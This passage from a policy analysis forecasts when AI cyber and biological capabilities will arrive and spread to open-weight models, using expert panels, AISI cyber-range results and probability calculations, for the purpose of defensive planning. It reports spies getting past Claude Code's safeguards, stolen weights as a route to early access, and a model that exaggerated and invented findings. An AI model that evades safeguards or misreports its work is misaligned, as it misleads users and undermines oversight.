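The most likely explanation is that the two questions were about different stages of the work. People underestimated how fast the models were gaining knowledge and overestimated how much that knowledge would help in the laboratory.

The first error was partly about what models could already do. A model outperformed the virologists within months of the survey, so many respondents probably did not know how good existing models were. Giving a panel up-to-date test results, or letting its members try the best model on problems they know well, would be an easy way to reduce this kind of error.

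Much of the second error came from overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI. The full sample expected models to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, or 2.25 times. If they had known that 6.6% of novices would succeed without models and had kept the same ratio, they would have predicted about 15% with models. The overestimated baseline therefore accounts for 12 of the 22 percentage points of error, and overconfidence in the models accounts for the other 10.

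By the same calculation, the virologists expected models to multiply novices' success rate by only 1.33, so the correct starting rate would have lowered their forecast to 9%, compared with 13% for the superforecasters. These ratios are rough because they compare group medians. The virologists' main mistake was to think that 30% of novices could do the work without AI, perhaps because skills they use every day no longer seem difficult to them. It may therefore be worth asking virologists how much a model helps, as long as someone else supplies the success rate for novices without AI.

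Chance in the trial can't explain the second error, because the top of the trial's 95% range for novices with models was 12.6%, still below the superforecasters' 16%. The second panel may have overcorrected after news that models were outscoring virologists, but neither study tested this.

Two studies are too few to calculate a correction from, but a government can put separate questions to two panels. It can ask one when models will reach a given score, and the other how many novices would succeed with a model at that level. If it asks only "When will novices be able to do this?", the two errors may partly cancel, and nobody will be able to tell by how much.

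### Forecasts of the harm itself

Panels in both studies also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least about 100,000 people. The median expert in the first study put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the best virologists on the test. A model had done so by the time the second panel was surveyed, but that panel's median was still 0.3%.

This is a reason to doubt that people will change their minds as much as they predict, though it doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the panels had different members. An official who wants to use a conditional forecast should ask the same people again once the condition has come true.

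Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again after the trial, and 65 of the 77 replied. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 had left it unchanged and nine had raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial found 25% success with models and 5% without. So they saw such trials as relevant to the danger, but expected even a fivefold uplift to only about double the risk.

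In the original survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range became much narrower after people saw the trial result and each other's answers. Such agreement can be misleading. The panel's median forecast for a repeat of the trial in 2026 was 7% success with models, and half the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people in the group, chance alone would often move the result by three percentage points either way. The panel also expected only 11% success by 2030, although Rodriguez and colleagues have found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back.

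The forecasts about countermeasures may be the most useful to a government. The median expert in the first study put the outbreak risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, a cut of almost 90% in the risk added by AI. These figures are expert opinion, but officials can use them to see which measures specialists would choose first.

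### Predicting test scores and company thresholds

AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran a survey that asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, including in cyber and biology. It received 421 responses between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the respondents were close on most software and mathematics tests but too low on hacking. They predicted a best score of 62% on Cybench, a hacking test, and the actual best was 82%. They underestimated hacking even though half of them thought AI would outperform people at every task by 2030, a view that might have led them to overestimate progress.

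The survey itself caused part of this error. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, say they gave respondents 35% as the best score so far, not knowing that the US government's testers had already measured 45%. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points, which would have produced a forecast of 72% from the correct starting score and halved the error. Epoch AI found two more reasons in the written explanations. Some respondents never extrapolated the trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

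AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on their other forecasts. Doing well one year also did not guarantee good forecasts the next. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but her forecast of time horizons for 2026 was too cautious.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. Respondents gave a 60% chance that a model would reach Medium for cyber, which happened within months. They gave a 30% chance that a model would reach High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI counts that as having happened too. But Binksmith and colleagues had said in May 2025 that they could not settle the question, because OpenAI had rewritten its framework in April. So whether the forecasters were wrong depends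 on whether one accepts the new category as equivalent to the old one.

Opinion shifted after OpenAI said in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AI and Biological Risk*, an essay written later that year, quotes a forecasting platform's odds of 65% for the same High rating. A forecast that rises after the developer's announcement gives a government little more warning than the announcement did.

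The essay also gives its author's own forecast that models would help novices with known biological weapons by late 2025 and help experts develop new ones by late 2026. The first date fits OpenAI's ratings, since Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 met the High level. Anthropic had reached the equivalent conclusion about Mythos 5.1 by September 2026.

The second date is based on a forecast about software. The forecaster expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by about December 2026, and assumed that a model this capable could also help with advanced biology. METR's November results suggest the software forecast was about right. If models can finish tasks of about 40 hours half the time, and the tasks they can finish 80% of the time are still four to six times shorter, those shorter tasks are now about seven to ten hours long. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 fell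 short of its threshold for novel weapons, so models have not clearly reached the biological capability that the forecaster used software to predict. The forecaster called software a very weak proxy, however, and used Anthropic's older wording of the threshold, which recent models come closer to meeting.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has repeatedly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since June 2025. Its eighth wave, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about METR's 80% time horizon for software, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters for the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed,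 METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

Officials could have spotted a problem with the answers at the time by converting them into doublings. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, which the experts expected within about eight months. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes another 1.2, but the median expert did not expect models to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies that the second step would take about three and a half years. It is more likely that people answered the two questions separately than that they expected such a sudden slowdown. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implied a milder slowdown. If the 80% horizon is now seven to ten hours, models have already reached eight hours or are very close to it.

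An organiser can make this check between the first and second rounds, and ask anyone whose answers imply a sharp slowdown to explain it.

The ninth wave asked when AI would first cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance of this by 2050. If it did happen, experts gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031. It would be easy to report the 25% alone, but the overall chance by 2031 is the product of the two:

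0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

In the same wave, experts expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next annual figure will therefore give early evidence about whether progress is slow or rapid, but the evidence will be weak because fraud can rise for many other reasons.

The wording of another question excluded an important event. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of a model on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Customers could already use the models, so the order did not count as restricting an initial release. A government that wants to know how soon states will intervene should ask about restrictions on both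 new models and those already in use.

### Verbal probabilities in British assessments

Intelligence agencies usually express forecasts in words. The NCSC uses a government yardstick in which terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" each stand for a range of probabilities. Its assessments also draw on classified information, which most expert panels never see.

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, the NCSC looked two years ahead. It predicted that AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks", which is hard to get wrong because it gives no amount. More usefully, it judged that more advanced uses of AI were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". This held up, since the first widely known case, the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, came to light in November 2025.

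The NCSC was less accurate about how attackers would use AI. It expected sophisticated attacks to require AI trained on good data, which only a few well-resourced groups had. The spies instead used a commercial coding tool. A country that watched only for groups building their own models would have missed the spies.

The 2024 assessment also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". That makes it a conditional forecast without a probability for the condition. A planner needs both parts:

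overall risk = risk without a breakthrough × chance of no breakthrough + risk with one × chance of one

The NCSC gave only a verbal version of the first term, and warned that a breakthrough could matter a great deal.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated 7 May 2025, judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" to be "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would need to stay involved. People still directed the espionage campaign, as the NCSC expected. But the break-in at Hugging Face had no human attacker, and the Astra models solved the Zero Energy range when given only a goal.

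The judgement looks wrong if it was about what models can do, although the range had no active defenders, but it may still be right if it was about what criminals and spies do in practice. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means the beginning or the end of that year. The same assessment warned that "technical surprise is likely", but did not say how far readers should discount its other judgements.

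One miss would not make the NCSC a poor forecaster. If "unlikely" means about 30%, for example, three in ten such events should happen. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), would be:

(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens, and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not

A lower score is better. If each assessment included a number, a closing date and a stated test, anyone could average these scores over several years and see whether the agency tends to expect AI capabilities later than they arrive.

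### When a correct forecast says little about capability

*Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), a question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's public platform, had much clearer terms. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. To count, an attack had to make substantial use of AI, be credibly attributed to a state and cause measurable disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours. The final forecast from the 67 forecasters was a 4% chance, and the answer was no.

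The forecasters' 4% estimate earned an excellent Brier score of 0.0016, but a single unlikely event that doesn't happen is little evidence of skill. The answer also depended on what states would do and what investigators could attribute within six months. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones while the question was still open, so an official who took the 4% as a sign that the capability was distant would have been wrong, even though the event didn't happen.

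RAND has since closed the platform and kept only an archive. A government that relies on outside platforms should save the exact questions and forecasts, so it can ask another group the same questions.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters have become good enough to use alongside people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The institute's earlier trend line had projected parity for November 2026.

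FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions for the test in 2024 and has to adjust for the difference in questions, which weakens the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but FRI accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

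Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving people and AI systems the same live questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so a larger team does not always forecast better.

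To make these systems more accurate, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) recommends combining several runs and then recalibrating, which means adjusting the probabilities to correct for past over- or underconfidence. In tests on Metaculus questions, recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. A government panel could recalibrate its human forecasts too, but only after enough of its questions had been resolved.

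It also warns about claims based on old questions, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data or in a search result. Only forecasts that the system made before the event should count in a decision about lead time.

AI forecasters are less well proven on conditional questions, which are the ones a government most needs to ask. Alexander reports that FRI had found them significantly worse at these about a year earlier, and that specialists still thought they trailed the best superforecasters on them. They also tend to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, Alexander writes, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

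AI forecasting systems can answer the same questions every week at little cost, while a human panel takes weeks to convene. If the forecast date for a capability moves sharply after a new model appears, officials can read the system's explanation, check the test scores it used and decide whether to call the human panel back early.

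## How long before others have the capability

Trend lines, human trials and expert panels mostly estimate when a frontier model will gain an ability. A government worried about misuse also needs to know how long the ability will take to spread:

lead time to access without safeguards = lead time to the first closed model + time to spread

After that comes a further delay before somebody uses it to do harm.

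### Using the interval to adapt

In 2025 Toner argued that a fixed level of AI ability could not be kept from terrorists indefinitely, and asked readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as copying a given ability got cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation, although inspectors could focus on enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck.

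Toner's alternative is to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the interval before a capability spreads. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for novices making known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving them meaningful help. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that one of its models had a similar capability, so a government that followed Toner's advice would have had well over a year to prepare.

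Toner also warns that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. People would then learn of that capability only after the buffer for it had ended.

Defenders also need access to the best models if they are to use them before attackers do. When the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. It recommends open-weight models as a partial fallback, so the release that ends the buffer could also give some defenders models that no foreign government can take away.

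Attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model as good as the best closed one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that open-weight models are already very useful for organising parts of an attack. It cites an evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released one to two months earlier, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws. A criminal who needs only the structured tasks therefore has almost no wait. The delay before open-weight models catch up differs by capability, so a government has to work out which capability its likely attackers lack.

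### Measuring the open-weight lag

To measure the lag, testers give the best open-weight model the same tests as older closed models and find the earliest closed model that did equally well:

open-weight lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the equal closed model

AISI did this in July 2026 with GLM-5.2, released in June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results, which measure different skills, so the range is not a margin of error. Seven months is the better starting point for a government worried about attacks on whole networks, although AISI considers that figure weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

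The estimate also applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months. Two estimates from a handful of models aren't enough to extend this trend and forecast that the lag will disappear within a year or so, and the next comparison showed little further narrowing. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared Moonshot's newest model with one that Anthropic had released in June. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October, about four months after Anthropic's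 release, and published the parameters in November, about five months after it. The November date matters more for misuse because Moonshot could still monitor and block users until then.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small company network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and two with a rate from 3% to 56%. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore be the weaker model, in which case it matches an older closed model and the lag is longer than five months.

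Even if open-weight models stay the same number of months behind the best closed models, attackers get better models every year. If the length of hacking task that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that open-weight models can do tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can. With a constant lag, the length of task that open-weight models can do also doubles every 4.7 months.

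### One model can have several lags

The British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows how much the answer depends on the test. The scores below are from UK AISI and CAISI, except the closed models' average on ExploitBench, which is from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
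|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench flaws where the model gained the power to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, but it never achieved the most serious result when it tried to turn known browser flaws into attacks. A single figure for its lag behind the closed models would hide this difference. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less from those models than the testers did.

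The measured gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In an earlier CAISI test on two sets of hacking problems, Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by 15 percentage points on CVE-Bench and 34 on Cybench. It trailed Claude Opus 4 by 16 points on CVE-Bench but only 7 on Cybench.

General tests can show no lag even when a test of cyber capability does. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra seven weeks earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also reports a lead of 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer terminal. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in every attempt it completed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro never solved it.

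One reason may be that, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the parameters. This is the kind of limited restraint that Toner favours, but the model still matched Mythos 5 on the other ranges, and AISI says it refused none of the cyber tasks.

Another possible reason is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If those outputs were mostly about general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have caught up faster in those subjects than in hacking. The allegation doesn't establish why the hacking scores were low. But if distillation helps developers catch up faster, the lag will be shortest for tasks that closed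 models do for customers without restriction.

Tests that have become too easy make the lag look too short. Epoch AI found that several tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to saturated, so the scores didn't show how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. An open-weight model that got top scores on the same tests would appear to equal Mythos Preview when it might only equal GPT-5.5. Before calculating a lag, a forecaster should check that the test still separates the newest closed models from each other.

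### Checking the July estimate

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimated in July, one would match it between August and November. AISI had warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce that spring's jump in hacking ability, so this forecast is a fair test of the method.

| Closed model | Released | Forecast for an equal open-weight model | Result by 8 December 2026 |
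|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August to November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro probably equalled it by November |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026 to January 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably; parameters published in November |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 | No equal yet |

The Mythos Preview forecast did well at predicting when others would reach equal ability. This is an inference that assumes Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as the earlier Mythos Preview. The forecast was slightly late as an estimate of when an open-weight model would first complete The Last Ones, because Kimi K3 did so once in July.

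Kimi K3's results also show that the same range can produce two different lags. Measured by the first complete attack, it was about three months behind Mythos Preview. But its average of 17 steps was closest to the 16 averaged by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released five months before Kimi K3. The average is the better guide to general ability because it uses all ten attempts, while the first success better indicates when a persistent attacker might get lucky.

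If the five-month lag from the December comparison holds, others would match GPT-6 Astra in about February 2027. The NCSC, whose assessment AISI cites, expects open-weight models to reach the current closed frontier sometime in 2027. This could happen later because Moonshot chose to weaken its model's exploit writing, or sooner if a competitor decides not to do the same.

### Ways around the lag

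The open-weight lag estimates when anyone can have the capability. Some groups will get it sooner.

Rival companies catch up faster than open-weight developers do. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones only weeks after Mythos Preview first did, and that defenders' promised head start was shrinking faster than expected. GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards, but an attacker who can't get one company's model can try to misuse another's.

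For anyone who gets past a closed model's safeguards, the lag is zero. State-sponsored spies did this with Claude Code in 2025. Thieves who copied a closed model's parameters could have the capability even before its release, and outsiders might never learn of the theft. Neither event follows a trend, so a forecaster has to assign each a probability. Suppose a hostile group has a 20% chance of defeating the safeguards before an equal open-weight model appears, and a 5% chance of obtaining stolen parameters. If the two are independent, the chance that the group has the capability early is:

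1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%

A government that planned only for the open-weight date would therefore have about a one-in-four chance of preparing too late for that group. The probabilities are invented, but leaving these routes out of the estimate is the same as assuming both probabilities are zero.

Falling costs can partly make up for a model's weakness, because an attacker can afford more attempts. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. If each attempt at some attack independently had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 51% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. The extra attempts wouldn't help if the model lacked a skill that the attack required.

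The cost of hardware remains a barrier for people who want to run a model in complete privacy. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, estimates that the equipment to run a leading open-weight model costs £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. A state or a large criminal group can afford that, and others can pay a hosting company to run the model. RUSI reviewed five such companies and found that none publicly documented a mandatory safety filter on every request. How soon a lone attacker could have the capability may therefore depend more on hosting companies' practices than on the price of chips.

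In biology, developers sometimes restrict access to a specialised AI tool but publish a paper describing it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute tested whether leading coding agents could re-create published biological tools from limited information, and considered what this meant for restrictions on access. If an agent can rebuild a tool this way, the lead time before others have the capability begins when the paper is published, even if the developer never releases the tool. Improvements in general coding ability would then shorten the lead time for biological tools too.

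AISI also studied open-weight protein models whose developers had left hazardous data out of the training. This safeguard worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training could weaken it. An open-weight biological model that is safe at release could therefore become dangerous later, without a new release for forecasters to notice. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so the lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber may not hold for biology.

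### Why availability is not use

People don't all move to the best open-weight model when it appears. CAISI found that in the month after each model's release, users downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Downloads are a poor measure of danger, though, because an attacker needs only one copy.

Many attackers also don't need the capability. Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A gang that makes money from stolen passwords and unpatched systems has little reason to learn a new method until the old one stops working. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Early use may therefore look like more attacks of familiar kinds,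 which are harder to attribute to AI than a spectacular new attack.

Forecasts need separate dates for when others gain a capability and when they use it. In 2025 the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to break into networks, which is a forecast about access. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published in November 2026, forecasts use when it warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

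A simple calculation connects the two:

expected successful attacks a year = groups with access × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 20 groups can use a capability while it exists only in closed models, 1% of them attempt an attack in a given year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. If an open-weight release increases the number of groups to 2,000 and nothing else changes, it rises to two a year. The new groups would probably be less skilled and have different motives, so a forecaster should estimate the rates of attempts and success again after a release. In biology, the difficulty of getting materials and doing laboratory work would keep the chance of success lower for longer.

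### Incidents as late evidence

An actual attack is convincing evidence of a capability, but the evidence comes late. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used Claude Code in September 2025 and disclosed it in November, so an official who waited for such a case before accepting that AI could carry out much of an intrusion would have learned this two months after Anthropic did. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the spies had to check its work.

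Anthropic could detect the campaign because the spies were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have been monitoring them. This may partly explain why RUSI found that most documented misuse involves closed models. As open-weight models improve and make misuse easier, public records of it could become less complete.

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models found a previously unknown flaw without anyone having planted a route for them. The incident therefore answers one common objection to results from cyber ranges, that the routes are planted. But Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the break-in to inadequate isolation and to OpenAI's decision to reduce the safeguards. It shows what the models could do at that date, but gives almost no information about how soon criminals would have similar models or choose to use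 them.

Signs of preparation can appear before any damage. RUSI cites a Google report from May 2026 about criminals who were planning to attack many targets through a previously unknown flaw. Google was highly confident that they had developed the exploit with AI. Such a report is more useful for estimating lead time than an account of a finished attack, because it dates the capability while there may still be time to patch the flaw.

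A lack of incidents is weak evidence that attackers lack the capability. If each AI-run intrusion had a one-in-five chance of becoming public within six months, and the chances were independent, five intrusions would all remain secret for that long about a third of the time:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The number of software flaws that attackers exploit can rise even when the percentage they exploit stays the same. For example, if researchers recorded 50,000 flaws in one year and 100,000 in the next, and attackers exploited 1.4% of them in both years, the number of exploited flaws would double from 700 to 1,400. Attackers may therefore have responded to better AI despite the steady percentage, but the doubling alone would not establish that they used AI. It also would not show how many attacks occurred, because one flaw can lead to a single attack or to thousands. The figure for the latest year would also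 tend to be too low, because attackers can start exploiting a flaw, and investigators can discover that they did, months after someone records it.

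## Combining the evidence and deciding when to act

Trend lines, trials and expert panels often give different dates for the same capability. A government needs to combine them into one estimate that still shows how much they differ, then decide whether it justifies spending money now.

### Building one estimate

The forecaster starts by giving each stage a distribution instead of a single date, such as the number of months by which the capability has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of having arrived. If several methods cover the same stage, the forecaster gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to one:

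P(by date t) = w₁ × P₁(by t) + w₂ × P₂(by t) + …

Each method's weight should depend on its record with similar questions. For example, in the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Weights proportional to those averages would be 72% for experts and 28% for superforecasters. Four questions are very few, so it is safer to move halfway back to equal weights, which gives 61% and 39%. Superforecasters did better than experts at predicting the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, so a question about novices needs different weights from one about test scores.

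The forecaster then has to allow for breaks in the trend. Hacking ability had two clear breaks between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026: the arrival of reasoning models and the jump of April 2026. If breaks happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next 12 months is:

1 − e^(−2/3) ≈ 49%

Two events are too few to establish a rate, so this figure is only a rough guide. The April jump also suggests how large a break can be. AISI's trend implied that the capability would take 23 months to arrive, but it took seven, about 0.3 times as long. In a simulation, the forecaster could therefore multiply the remaining time by 0.3 whenever a break occurs. The simulation could also include some runs in which progress slows down.

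A short computer program can run this calculation 10,000 times. In each run, it picks a method according to the weights, draws a time for each stage, randomly determines whether a break occurs, and adds up the times. When the totals are sorted from shortest to longest, the 500th is the 5th percentile, the 5,000th is the median, and the 9,500th is the 95th percentile.

The program should not draw each stage independently, because the same causes affect several of them. Cheaper computing and better training methods help closed and open-weight developers alike, so a short wait for the first closed model makes a short open-weight lag more likely. But a short wait can also lead to a longer lag, since a sudden advance by one company leaves its competitors with more to catch up on.

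Suppose the first closed model is 14 months away on average, with a standard deviation of six months, and the lag averages six months, with a standard deviation of three. If both follow a bell curve, the average total is 20 months, but the early end of the range depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the stages | Standard deviation of the total | Time by which there is a 5% chance of arrival |
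|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.2 months | 11.5 months |
| 0 | 6.7 months | 9.0 months |
| 0.5 | 7.9 months | 6.9 months |
| 1 | 9.0 months | 5.2 months |

Few people can estimate a correlation directly, so it is easier to have the program first choose a scenario, such as fast or slow progress, and then draw a value for every stage based on that scenario.

### When will an open-weight model solve Zero Energy?

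The exact question is when a developer will first publish the parameters of a model that completes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, without human help in at least one of ten attempts. The range must be the version used for the December 2026 results, because AISI plans to change it. The answer is the date the developer publishes the parameters, even if AISI tests the model later.

The first stage ended on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Adding AISI's open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months gives a range of 3 January to 3 April 2027 for a comparable open-weight model. That range is too narrow, because the lag estimate is based on only two comparisons.

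The date could be earlier because the lag measures the time to reach equal ability, whereas the question requires only one success. A model can succeed once before it reaches equal ability, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones.

There are more reasons to expect a later date. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, Moonshot deliberately weakened its latest model's exploit writing, and distillation may help less with tasks that closed models refuse to do. A developer could also decide not to publish a model this capable, or its government could forbid publication.

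These reasons suggest four scenarios. The weights are assumptions, and within each scenario every date is equally likely.

| Scenario | Months after GPT-6 Astra's release | Dates | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusually early success | Under 4 | Before 3 January 2027 | 5% |
| The lag measured in July 2026 continues | 4 to 7 | 3 January to 3 April 2027 | 50% |
| The lag of 2025 returns | 6 to 10 | 3 March to 3 July 2027 | 25% |
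| Developers struggle with this capability or withhold it | 10 to 22 | 3 July 2027 to 3 July 2028 | 20% |

The July lag gets the largest weight because it gave roughly the right dates for models that matched Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The combined forecast has a median of mid-March 2027 and a 90% range from early January 2027 to early April 2028. Only 56% of the probability falls within the original window of January to April 2027.

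In response to AISI's result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. To choose between a 12-month defence programme and quicker measures, a minister also needs to know how likely each is to be late. The table assumes that work starts on 8 December 2026. Its last column weights the slow scenario at 50% and the July lag at 20%.

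| Response time | Chance the model arrives first | Chance with more weight on the slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 6% |
| 3 months | 42% | 20% |
| 6 months | 75% | 45% |
| 12 months | 89% | 72% |

The 12-month programme will probably be late with either set of weights. Even if the slow scenario were certain, the chance of finishing in time would be 43%. For a 50% chance, the government would have had to start in March 2026, before any model had completed even The Last Ones. The programme may still be worth starting, because attacks would continue after the model appeared, but the government should begin with measures that take a month or two.

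### When will a quarter of novices succeed?

The biological question is when a developer will release a model good enough that 25% of novices using it would complete all three core tasks in a repeat of Active Site's trial. In the 2025 trial, 5.2% of the novices who had models did so. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median forecasts of 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% by 2030.

Those two medians imply a growth rate. The odds rise from 0.075 to 0.124 in four years, so they double about every 5.6 years. Odds of one to three, which correspond to 25%, are another 2.1 doublings above the 2026 level:

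5.6 × log₂(0.333 / 0.075) ≈ 12 years

This puts the date at about the end of 2038. The panel did not forecast that date, and the calculation assumes that the slow growth continues after 2030.

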